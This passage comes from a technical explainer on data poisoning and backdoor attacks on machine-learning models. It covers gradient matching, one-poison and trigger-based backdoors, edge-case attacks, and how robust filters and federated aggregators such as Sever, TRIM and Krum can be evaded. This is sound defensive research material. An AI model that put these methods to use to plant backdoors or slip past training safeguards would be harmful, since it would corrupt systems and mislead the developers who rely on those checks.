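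For example, suppose a linear regression has 10,000 independent input features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcomes differ from the best possible predictions by noise of variance 1. Then σ and λ are both about 1, and the average clean loss at the optimum is 0.5. Out of a million training examples, 10,000 are poisoned. The attacker wants to change the prediction at one input x, whose length is about 100, and displaces the poisoned gradients by 10 along x.

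- The variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 2, far below the threshold of 12.
- The average gradient shifts by 0.1, and so the parameters move by 0.1.
- The average clean loss rises from 0.5 to 0.505.
- The prediction at x changes by 0.1 × 100 = 10.

A random input has a component of about 1 along x, so a typical clean prediction changes by only about 0.1. If the clean model's error on the target was 1, the target's gradient has length 100 and the first-order formula gives a rise in loss of 10. The actual rise is larger because the squared loss curves upward. When the error grows from 1 to 11, the loss grows from 0.5 to 60.5.

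Having more parameters helps the attacker. Sever's bound on the parameter shift does not depend on the number of parameters, d, but the length of a single input or gradient grows with √d, and the damage to the target is the product of the shift and this length.

Some directions have almost no curvature. In a spam filter, the weight for a word that appears in no clean email has no effect on the average clean loss. Suppose a method filters gradients at every training step but lets through a constant shift b. Along a direction with curvature λ, t steps of gradient descent with step size η move the parameters by (b/λ)(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ), or by ηbt if λ is zero. With b = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the displacements are as follows.

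| Curvature λ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Final rise in average clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

An attacker can move the parameters far along a weakly curved direction, but this raises the clean loss. Movement along a flat direction can be larger and leaves the clean loss unchanged. The clean gradient along a flat direction is zero at every step, so the model satisfies the theorem's conclusion there however far the parameters have moved. A penalty on large parameters would help because it adds curvature. With a curvature of 0.01, it would stop the drift in the last row at 10.

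The table assumes that the poison's effect on the gradient stays constant. With common losses, this effect shrinks as the model learns the poisoned examples, and the drift slows or stops once the model fits them.

### Can an attacker produce the gradients?

The calculation so far assumes the attacker can choose gradients freely. This is nearly true in federated learning, where malicious devices send gradients directly to the server. In other settings, the attacker has to find training examples that produce the desired gradients, and such examples may not exist.

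In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) treat a parameter setting as reachable by an attacker if the clean and poisoned gradients cancel there. In least-squares regression, the gradient of an example, (w·x − y)x, can take any value, so an attacker can reach any setting with any positive amount of poison. In logistic regression, however, the inner product of w with an example's gradient is never below about −0.28. So if the inner product of w with the average clean gradient is 0.0028, the attacker must add poison amounting to at least 1% of the clean data. If that inner product is negative, there is no minimum.

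Even for least squares, a filter sets a minimum on the fraction ε of the data that an attacker must poison. To hold the parameters where the average clean gradient has length g, the poisoned data must shift the average gradient by g, and Sever allows a shift of at most about σ√(11ε). The attacker therefore needs ε to be at least about g²/(11σ²), which is only 0.09% of the data for g = 0.1σ but 9% for g = σ. Filtering thus makes it much harder to move the parameters far in curved directions but does little to prevent small displacements.

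### Gradient matching

In deep networks, nobody can solve directly for the poison that produces a given model, because testing each candidate would require a full training run. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) found an approach that needs less computation, which became known as gradient matching. The attacker makes barely visible changes to a small share of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses these changes so that the images' combined training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. Each ordinary training step that fits the altered images also pushes the network towards giving the target the wrong label.

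Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction of the gradients, because their lengths vary greatly during training. They proved that if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough, ordinary training converges to a stationary point of the attacker's loss. Persistent alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker computes the alignment at the parameters of an already trained network, while the victim starts from random ones. In the training runs they measured, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout for the poisoned network and turned negative for a clean one.

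Their main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They picked ten targets at random and trained eight new networks for each. With 1% of the training images altered, 90% of the networks assigned the target to the class the attacker had chosen. On a benchmark that allowed only fainter changes, the rate was 45%, and it fell to 8% when the network's design differed from the one the attacker had prepared for. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of them altered.

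Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by around 0.1 percentage points. In one case it fell from 92.25% to 92.12%, a net loss of 13 correct answers on 10,000 test images. The attack depended on having few targets. With 4% of the training images altered, the success rate was 95% for a single target, 65% per target with four targets, and 18% per target with sixteen.

Geiping and colleagues also tried to remove the poison by filtering out images that were outliers in the network's internal features. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, compared with an expected 200 for random removal. They did not test a filter on gradients.

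Later work found less uniform success rates. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient matching on 100 photographs of airplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. Each combination of photograph and class had eight trials, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

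Xu and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which targets are hard to attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each image was classified correctly throughout training. Gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 classified correctly least often. However, some easy targets needed no attack, since the clean model already predicted the attacker's class in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations across all ten classes.

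The network's confidence at the end of training did not predict whether the attack would succeed. In one comparison, two groups of images both had an average final confidence above 99%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. The training record predicted success better on CIFAR-10, but it failed on a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images per class.

An attack can fail even with enough poison to hold a network at parameters where it misclassifies the target, because training may not lead to those parameters. Xu and colleagues adapted the threshold of Lu and colleagues to estimate the least poison that could hold the network there. For the classes they compared, the estimates averaged between 0.04% and 0.34%. The attacker had 1% poison and still failed about half the time on the hard airplanes.

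Lee and colleagues tested the gradient matching attack against their gradient filter, RandEigen. Like Sever, RandEigen removes outliers along the direction of greatest variance, but it does so at every training step. It uses no preset threshold and normally stops filtering once the greatest variance no longer falls. On the MNIST handwritten-digit images, it cut the attack's success rate from 87.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.1%. The poisoned gradients were already outliers at the first training step.

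This is strong evidence that the original gradient matching attack exceeds the tolerated shift, at least on a simple dataset. The attack was not designed to stay within that shift. It controls the direction of the poison's gradients but does not limit the variance they add. Lee and colleagues warn that other attacks might succeed while biasing each training step only slightly, and leave those to future work.

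### When the model fits the poison

RandEigen filters throughout training, while Sever waits until the base learner has converged. For a flexible model, waiting can make the filter useless.

A large network can often fit every training example, which is called interpolation. For log loss, at least when there are two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the example's label. If training raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.999, the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001. Other things equal, the gradient becomes 500 times shorter and the example's score 250,000 times smaller. This happens to clean and poisoned examples alike, so Sever computes scores close to zero for all of them, stops in the first round and returns the poisoned model.

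In Sever's spam experiment, some poisoned messages also had zero gradient, but removing other poisoned messages exposed them. The classifier was linear and could not fit all the data, so the first round always had something to remove. Filtering has no such starting point when the model interpolates its training data.

Filtering earlier in training could help, since early gradients are large and the MNIST result suggests that they can reveal the poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues considered this but chose to filter after convergence, mainly because filtering is slower than an ordinary gradient step. Filtering at every step would also still let through a small shift each time, and these shifts accumulate in flat directions.

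Interpolation does not contradict Sever's theorem, which requires the good training examples to represent the clean distribution at every parameter setting. An interpolating network has almost no gradient on its training examples but still makes errors on new ones, where the gradients can be large. If those gradients do not cancel, the theorem's condition fails.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the theorem's conditions usually hold when the number of examples is at least on the order of d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the loss. At 1% contamination, that means about 100 examples per parameter. ResNet-18, the network used in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, has roughly 2²³ parameters by Lee and colleagues' count, so it would need about 840 million training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

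With too few examples, even clean gradients appear to vary too much. If n gradients vary independently in d directions with variance σ² in each, the largest sample variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))²σ², by random matrix theory. For d = 10,000 and a million examples, this is 1.2σ², well below Sever's threshold of 12σ². For a thousand examples it is 17σ², and the filter would start to delete clean data even without an attacker. Among such fluctuations, the filter could easily miss poison that adds only σ² along one direction.

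The gradients of real networks vary much less evenly than this. At 1% contamination, MNIST's 60,000 training images satisfy the sample-size condition for only about 600 parameters, far fewer than a practical neural network has. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and RandEigen still stopped gradient matching on MNIST. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a filter will work on a large network.

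## Why does low loss on clean data not rule out a backdoor?

Inputs that carry a backdoor's trigger may never occur in clean data. If they don't, they have zero weight in the average clean loss, so the attacker doesn't need any of the extra loss that a robust-training guarantee allows.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates. Every clean input has the form (x₁, 0), where x₁ lies between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1, and its label is the sign of x₁. The trigger sets the second coordinate to 2. A linear classifier with weights (1, b) computes x₁ + bx₂, which equals x₁ on every clean input, so its average clean hinge loss is zero for any b. On the triggered input (−1, 2), the output is −1 + 2b, which is positive once b exceeds 0.5. If b exceeds 2.5, the trigger makes the classifier label every negative input as positive. Even a guarantee of the lowest possible clean loss therefore does not rule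 out a backdoor.

Training can easily produce such a classifier. Suppose the attacker adds copies of (−1, 2) with the label +1. The loss gradient with respect to b is proportional to the second coordinate, which is zero for clean examples, so only the poisoned examples affect b. Training can settle at weights such as (2, 2), where every clean example has a margin of at least 2 and the poisoned ones have a margin of exactly 2. All hinge losses and gradients are then zero. If Sever's base learner stops there, the filter removes nothing, as with any model that fits all its training data. Sever's theorem still holds because the gradient of the average clean loss is zero at (2, 2).

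### Directions that clean data do not use

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) extends this example to a general theory. As *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) explains, the theory adds an attacker to a standard model of learning in which some classifier available to the learner labels every clean input correctly. The learner picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker knows the clean distribution and can add training examples but not remove any. The attacker draws clean examples from one class, applies the trigger, relabels them as the other class (the target label) and adds them to the training set. With probability one, the trigger must leave a clean input's true label unchanged.

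The attack succeeds if two conditions hold. First, some available classifier fits the whole poisoned training set without error. Second, however many clean examples the learner has, with high probability the classifier it picks gives the target label to nearly all triggered inputs from the other class.

Manoj and Blum prove that the attack succeeds against linear classifiers whenever the clean inputs have d coordinates but lie in a subspace of dimension s < d. The trigger adds a fixed vector η perpendicular to that subspace.

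1. Let w* be the true weights, chosen within the subspace, and let R be the largest value of |w*·x| on clean inputs.
2. Let t be the target label, +1 or −1, and set w = w* + t(2R/‖η‖²)η.
3. On a clean input, η·x is zero, so w·x = w*·x and the prediction is correct.
4. On a triggered input, w·(x + η) = w*·x + 2Rt. Since |w*·x| is at most R, the result has the sign of t.

In the two-dimensional example, w* is (1, 0), R is 5 and η is (0, 2), so the construction gives the weights (1, 5).

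These steps show only that a backdoored classifier exists. To show that the learner will pick one, Manoj and Blum use a standard result on sample sizes. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If a classifier from the class makes no errors on a random sample of order (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/a, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has an error rate of at most a on the distribution that produced the sample. Manoj and Blum apply this result once to the clean examples and once to the poisoned ones.

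The number of poisoned examples needed therefore does not depend on the number of clean ones. For 57 features, a 10% failure rate on triggered inputs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 600 poisoned examples, ignoring constants. That is 6% of a training set of 10,000 and 0.006% of a training set of 10 million. Sever's bound depends on the contamination fraction, so it tightens as the developer collects more clean data, but the attacker's 600 examples are still enough to backdoor an unfiltered learner. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) cites experiments in which the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model was also nearly constant.

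The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of length about √(s/d) inside a given s-dimensional subspace. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that length is about 0.1, and the component outside the subspace has length about 0.995. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works as a trigger with high probability if d is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ². Here γ is the margin, the smallest distance from a clean input to the true decision boundary. When d is this large, the part of the trigger inside the subspace is too short to change any true label.

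### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum use memorization capacity to measure how much room a learning problem leaves for backdoors. This capacity depends on the true classifier, the clean distribution and the class of classifiers available to the learner. It is the largest number k of nonempty, non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign one label to each set, some available classifier assigns those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on clean inputs with probability 1.

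In the two-dimensional example, the triggered negative inputs form such a set, since (1, 0) labels them all negative and (1, 5) labels them all positive. Clean inputs fall in such a set with probability zero, because otherwise one of the two labellings would misclassify some clean inputs.

The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional data that lies in an s-dimensional subspace, it is at least d − s. For instance, if images have 784 pixels and 84 of them are always black, the capacity is at least 84.

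To decide whether a backdoor is possible, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that an attacker can create by applying a permitted trigger to all the inputs of one class. They prove two results about this restricted capacity:

- if it is at least 1, an attack succeeds, with a number of poisoned examples of the order given above;
- if it is zero, no attack can succeed in the sense defined above.

A capacity of k also lets the attacker install k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

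The second result has a short proof. Suppose an attack succeeds. If the triggered inputs have positive probability in clean data, then giving most of them the wrong label lowers clean accuracy, and a learner with enough clean examples would not pick such a classifier. If they have zero probability, the attack has produced a classifier that mislabels them but is right on clean data. The true classifier labels them correctly, so both labellings are possible and the capacity is at least 1.

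Capacity can be positive even when clean data fill the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is positive above 0.5 and negative below. A learner whose classifiers may change sign up to three times can label the single point 0.25 positive and everything else correctly. A trigger that replaces every negative input with 0.25 then makes the classifier label them all positive, while its error rate on clean data stays at zero. Each memorised point uses two extra sign changes, so if the true labels change sign s times and the learner allows d changes, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. The backdoor is possible because the learner allows more sign changes than the true labels need, just as unused directions made backdoors possible for linear classifiers.

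### One poisoned example

The count of 600 comes from a general theorem about learning. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker may need only one poisoned example if its input vector can be very long. The attacker knows no individual training example but, for a linear support vector machine, does know the number n of clean examples, a bound R on the length of clean inputs, a bound B on the size of the classifier's outputs, and the constant C in the training loss ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of hinge losses). The attacker picks a random direction and submits one example x_p of length r in that direction, with the label +1. The trigger adds B·x_p to an input.

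1. At the minimum of the training loss, w equals C times the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples with margin below 1. (An example with margin exactly 1 may count in part.)
2. Suppose w·x_p, the margin of the poisoned example, is below 1. The poisoned example is then in the sum and contributes Cr² to w·x_p.
3. The clean examples can subtract at most CnτRr, where τ bounds the size of the cosine between x_p and any clean training input.
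4. If r² − nτRr exceeds 1/C, then w·x_p must exceed 1, which contradicts step 2. So w·x_p is at least 1.
5. Clean outputs are never below −B, and the trigger adds at least B, so the classifier labels every triggered input positive.

The required length depends heavily on τ. With C = 1 and a direction that clean data do not use, τ is zero and r need only exceed 1. With 2,000 clean inputs of length at most 1 and τ = 0.5, r must exceed 1,000, and a simple check on input length would find the example. Peinemann and colleagues state that they do not study detection. Much shorter examples were enough in their experiments on a spam dataset and CIFAR-10, where a single poisoned example no longer than the longest clean input produced a backdoor that worked on every test input. However, the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that long.

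If all clean data are zero along the poison's direction, the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a model trained without the poison. The weight vector w is the sum of a part parallel to the poison's direction and a part perpendicular to it. The clean losses depend only on the perpendicular part, and the poison's loss depends only on the parallel part. By Pythagoras, the penalty ½‖w‖² is the sum of a penalty on each part. Training therefore solves two independent problems, and the solution to the clean one is the same with or without the poison. No test on clean inputs can distinguish the two models. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a feature that was zero in all clean data, and found that the two models made identical predictions on 100 test inputs.

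Such features occur in practice, for example as unused pixels or categories that never change. When the clean data and the poison do interact, one poisoned example among n has little weight. Peinemann and colleagues show that the clean risk (the expected gap between the model's predictions and the best possible ones) is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the risk on the mixture of clean data and poison. For n = 2,000, this factor is 1.0005.

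They prove similar results for linear regression and for neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In regression the attacker wants a specific number as output, so they must be able to query the trained model to set the trigger's strength. The network theorem requires very wide layers, training that moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values, and no bias terms, the constants that networks usually add in each layer. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. For a network f this gives

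f(x + αx_p) = αf(x_p + x/α).

As α grows, x/α shrinks, and the right-hand side approaches α times the output on the poisoned example. Training has made that output positive, so a strong enough trigger overrides any clean input. The theorem covers few networks in use, because most have biases and training moves their weights a long way.

### When clean data vary along the trigger

Manoj and Blum also describe problems with no memorization capacity. One is linear classification with a decision boundary through the origin, where clean data can occur anywhere in a convex region. Tilting the boundary within the region would mislabel a wedge of inputs that occurs with positive probability, so the learner cannot memorize anything without making errors on clean data.

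However, zero capacity rules out only perfect backdoors. Suppose the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of always zero. Then only positive multiples of (1, 0) agree with the true labels with probability 1, so the capacity is zero. The weights (1, 1) still classify (−1, 2) as positive, and they misclassify a clean input only if its noise is at least ten standard deviations from zero. A learner would need about 10²³ clean examples to expect one such input. With the squared loss, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the average clean loss by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

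Seddik and Seddik calculate exactly how a backdoor affects clean accuracy for two Gaussian classes and a model that minimises squared loss. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class and flips the labels. When π is small, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², while the attack's success rate rises in proportion to π. Poisoning aimed at a single chosen input follows the same pattern, with a linear gain for the attacker and a quadratic effect on overall performance.

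The success rate also depends on the strength of the trigger. In a linear model, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same success rate. Seddik and Seddik compare this with a model that has one extra unit, which squares the input's component along a learned direction. They assume that this direction matches the trigger as closely as possible. Under that assumption, the same reduction in poisoned examples requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. For a clean accuracy of 93%, π = 1% and a trigger five standard deviations long, their limiting formulas give a success rate of roughly 14% for the linear model and 77% for the model with the extra unit, compared with 7% without poison.

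For a trigger along one of the principal axes of the clean data, the strength required is proportional to the data's standard deviation along that axis. The attacker can therefore use the weakest trigger in the directions where clean data vary least. (Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their prose, but their formula gives this result.) Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* for penalised linear models with squared loss, provided the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) show in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that if clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough.

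Flynn and colleagues also found that an attack can fail if the trigger used in training is too strong. In the two-dimensional example, fitting a poisoned example (−1, 2) with a margin of 1 requires b = 1, while fitting (−1, 20) requires only b = 0.1. If the attacker trains with (−1, 20) but can add a trigger of only 2 at test time, the output on (−1, 2) is −0.8 and the attack fails. When the researchers strengthened the training trigger and held the test-time trigger fixed, attack success rose, peaked and then fell, while clean accuracy rose throughout. They saw the same pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the training set poisoned. Because clean accuracy and attack success rise together up to the peak, a developer cannot take higher clean accuracy as a sign of a weaker backdoor.

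### Rare natural inputs

Some inputs occur naturally but are so rare that a training or test set is unlikely to contain any. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) study backdoors on such inputs in *Attack of the Tails*, mainly for federated learning. They define a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input has probability at most p under the clean distribution, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because a defender can more easily detect inputs that never occur naturally. In one attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, they used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 has no planes in that livery. An unaltered input can activate such a backdoor. In terms of the four attack goals, this is a subpopulation attack on a very rare subpopulation.

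The average clean loss gives little protection to inputs this rare. Wang and colleagues ask whether a backdoored model exists near a given clean one, and link the answer to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly at test time to make a model err. Suppose that for every edge-case input, some change of length less than *a* makes the network give the attacker's label. The aim is to alter the weights *W* of one layer so that the network gives that label to the unchanged inputs.

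1. For each clean example, the new weights W′ must produce the same output from the layer as W did.
2. For each edge-case example, W′ must produce the output that W gave for the slightly changed version of the input.
3. These requirements are linear equations in W′. They have a solution if the vectors that enter the layer, one for each example, are linearly independent.

The required change in the weights is at most a√m/ρ, where m is the number of edge-case examples and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of those vectors. With a = 0.1, m = 25 and ρ = 1, the bound is 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which was still an open problem when they wrote. They also prove a lower bound on the change. This lower bound grows if edge-case inputs produce nearly the same vectors as clean ones, which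 gives an attacker a reason to choose unusual inputs.

Linear independence is a demanding assumption because the vectors must have at least as many entries as there are examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the layer would need at least 50,000 inputs. The new model also matches the old one only on the listed examples, not on the whole clean distribution. The theorem concerns changes to weights, which a malicious participant in federated learning can submit directly, but it does not show that training on poisoned data would produce the same change.

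Wang and colleagues give two further results on how hard it is to detect a backdoor in a finished model. The first is that checking whether a ReLU network equals a given function on every input with coordinates between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in all cases could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. This result concerns the hardest cases, and it assumes that the defender has a perfect reference function and wants exact equality. The task may be easier for a defender who faces a typical backdoored network and would accept a test that usually works.

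The second result uses two constructed functions, with inputs spread evenly over the same range. One function is zero everywhere. The other is positive only if the average of the n coordinates exceeds a threshold. The published sketch sets the threshold at one half, which half of all inputs exceed, but the argument also works for a higher threshold such as three quarters. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of inputs whose average exceeds three quarters is at most e^(−n/8), which is less than 10⁻⁴² for images of 784 pixels. Both functions are flat everywhere else, so a search that follows gradients from random starting points almost certainly finds no difference. Real images are far from evenly spread, however, and a defender who guessed that bright images were suspicious would find this backdoor at once.

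### Learners that can expose a backdoor

A learner with some prior knowledge can detect a backdoor better than one that only counts training errors. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that knows the largest margin γ with which a linear classifier can separate the clean data. The learner looks for weights w of length at most 1/γ that give every training example a value y(w·x) of at least 1. Such weights always exist if all the data are clean. Manoj and Blum prove that none exist if the training set has enough clean and poisoned examples and the trigger has length at most γ.

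The proof is by contradiction. If such weights did fit everything, some input x from the negative class would have w·x at most −1, and adding the attacker's trigger η would make w·(x + η) at least 1. Then w·η would be at least 2, and since w has length at most 1/γ, η would have length at least 2γ. So if the learner cannot reach zero loss, the training set must be contaminated.

In the two-dimensional example, γ is 1 and the weights may have length at most 1. If the clean examples include x₁ = 1 or x₁ = −1, only the weights (1, 0) fit them, and those weights fail on the poison. But the check depends on an accurate value of γ. If the learner allowed a length of 1.5, the weights (1, 1), whose length is about 1.41, would fit all the examples, clean and poisoned, and the backdoor would remain. A developer with only contaminated data may not know γ. Many real datasets also have no margin, so the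 loss would be above zero even without an attacker.

Adversarial training instead relies on knowledge of the trigger. The learner counts an error on an example if any permitted trigger would make the classifier mislabel it. Suppose 1% of the training set is poisoned and about half the clean examples belong to the class that the attacker wants mislabelled. A backdoored classifier then has an error of about 50%, because the trigger works on nearly all of those examples. A classifier that ignores triggers and is otherwise correct errs only on the poisoned 1%, so the learner chooses it over the backdoored one. If even the best available classifier has a high error, the learner rejects the data as corrupted.

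Manoj and Blum prove that with enough data one of these two outcomes occurs with high probability. In their tests of adversarial training on MNIST digits, the training error, counted this way, rose with the share of poisoned examples, and the classifiers with low error also resisted the trigger on test images. Under similar assumptions, they show that learning such a classifier is nearly equivalent to filtering out the poison. The learner must know the family of triggers the attacker might use and minimise the worst case over all of them, which can be computationally infeasible.

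## What happens when robust training meets targeted and backdoor attacks in experiments?

In experiments, robust training often weakens targeted and backdoor attacks and sometimes stops them. The outcome depends mostly on how much the poisoned data differs from clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues measured only overall test error, so the evidence on these attacks comes from other groups.

### Sever against subpopulation attacks

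Jagielski and colleagues ran the most direct test of Sever. They took a network pretrained on other photographs and retrained its last layer, which has about 8,000 parameters, to classify 7,000 photographs of faces by gender. They grouped the faces into 100 clusters by the network's internal features. To attack a cluster, they added mislabeled faces from it to the training data.

They measure the size of an attack by its poisoning rate α, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of honest training examples in the attacked subpopulation. The clusters they damaged most had roughly 50 training photographs each, so at α = 2 about 100 poisoned photographs outnumber the honest ones in the cluster two to one, while making up only 1.4% of the whole training set.

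They compared ordinary training with Sever and with TRIM, a filter that repeatedly trains a model and drops the examples with the highest loss. They gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. The table gives the average target damage over the four clusters they report at each rate.

| Poisoning rate α | Ordinary training | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
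| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

At best, Sever cut target damage from 0.48 to 0.17, at α = 2. At worst, damage rose from 0.12 to 0.13, at α = 0.5. Jagielski and colleagues call both filters inconsistent, which is fair for single clusters, but Sever reduced damage in 11 of 12 comparisons. The individual figures are also noisy, because a cluster probably had only about 40 test photographs and a change of 0.01 corresponds to less than one photograph.

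So Sever helped against an attack that its theorem does not cover, but at α = 2 the attack still added errors on about one in six faces in the attacked clusters. Even without a filter, average accuracy would not have revealed the attack. At α = 1, the undefended attacks on the five worst clusters lowered accuracy on all other faces by an average of 0.3 percentage points. The comparison of Sever and TRIM covers only target damage, so it does not show how much the filters lowered accuracy on other faces.

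TRIM did worse on film reviews. Against the most damaging attacks at α = 2, it did not help when Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last part of a language model, and it reduced the damage by about 8% when they retrained the whole model.

### How a filter comes to remove honest examples

A filter that uses the current model to judge which examples are poisoned can remove honest examples and keep the attacker's. Suppose a subpopulation has 20 honest examples and the attacker adds 30 with the opposite label. Suppose also that all 50 have nearly the same input and that the model can fit this group without affecting any other.

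1. To minimise log loss, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 30/50 = 0.6.
2. Each honest example then has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and each poisoned one a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51.
3. TRIM, told to drop 30 examples, drops all 20 honest ones and only 10 poisoned ones.
4. The remaining examples in the group all carry the attacker's label, so the next model gives that label with near certainty.

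Sever also removes the honest examples first. The honest gradients are proportional to 0.6 and the poisoned ones to 0.4, in opposite directions, so the honest examples score 0.36 and the poisoned ones 0.16. With 10 poisoned examples instead of 30, the order of the scores reverses and both filters remove the poison first. In this idealised group, both filters start with the examples that have the minority label.

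Jagielski and colleagues showed the effect with logistic regression on three synthetic groups of 20 points, attacking one group with 30 poisoned points. TRIM removed real points and made the damage worse, and Sever behaved similarly.

The face data follow the majority rule less closely. At α = 2, where the poison had a clear majority, TRIM cut the damage in one cluster from 0.48 to −0.02. This is probably because a last-layer classifier uses the same parameters for every cluster, so clean faces in neighbouring clusters can outweigh the poison. A model that decides each subpopulation separately lacks this protection, and Jagielski and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for learners of that kind.

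### Filters designed for backdoors

Some filters use a network's internal features, instead of its gradients, to detect anomalies. Spectral signatures scores examples much as Sever does, by their projection onto the direction in which the features vary most. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into groups and discards a suspicious group. Jagielski and colleagues tested both defenses on the subpopulation that each attack damaged most.

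| Data and filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 0.222 | 0.188 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 0.222 | 0.290 |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 0.506 | 0.477 |
| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 0.506 | 0.517 |

On the film reviews, spectral signatures found slightly less poison than random deletion would have. Activation clustering found every poisoned face but deleted a quarter of the training set, and accuracy on the other faces fell by 3.8 percentage points. The damage to the target barely shrank, because the defense had also removed clean data that the model needed.

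These tests date from 2020 and 2021. RandEigen, a newer gradient filter from Lee and colleagues, has done much better against the same type of attack. They tested it against a subpopulation attack on MNIST digits with less than 5% contamination. The attack's success rate fell from 93.0% to 3.1%, and accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 92.5%. As in their gradient matching test, though, the dataset was easy and the attacker did not try to hide the poison's gradients among the clean ones.

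### Federated learning and the choice of an average

In federated learning, the server usually sees one update from each device but not the training examples used to compute it. Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average of these updates with an aggregate that a few hostile devices cannot move far.

Krum is an early robust aggregator. For n devices, of which at most f are hostile, it scores each update by the sum of its distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. It then keeps only the update with the lowest score, so an update far from the rest cannot be selected.

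An attacker can succeed with an update that is not far from the honest ones. For example, a model might have 10,000 parameters, with honest updates that vary independently with standard deviation 1 in each.

- Two honest updates typically lie √2 × 100 ≈ 141 apart, because each has its own random variation.
- The hostile device estimates the honest average and adds a displacement of 10 in the direction it wants. It adds no random variation.
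- Its distance to each honest update is about √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5.

The hostile update therefore looks more central than any honest one, and Krum selects it. The displacement could be almost 100 before the update lost this advantage. Under plain averaging with 10 devices, the same update would have moved the model by only 1.

In an early simulation with ten devices, Krum selected the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model misclassified the attacker's chosen image but still performed well on everything else. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, also failed to stop a targeted attack.

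Wang and colleagues tested three attack methods against more defenses, using rarer inputs such as their mislabelled images of Southwest Airlines planes. Attackers made up as little as 0.5–1% of devices, and in the main comparison a hostile device took part in one round out of ten.

- The hostile device changes only its training data and then trains normally.
- The device also controls its training. After some steps it pulls its parameters back to within a fixed distance of the current global model, so that the server cannot reject the update for being too large.
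- The device additionally scales up its update to cancel the effect of averaging. With ten equal devices, it multiplies its change by ten. If the honest devices send almost no change, the new global model is the attacker's model. The scaled update must also respect the distance limit.

Attackers who controlled their own training defeated every defense in the comparison. These defenses included limits on the size of an update, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several central updates), an approximate geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) and a small amount of added noise. Krum sometimes strengthened the attack because it discarded the honest participants' updates and kept the attacker's.

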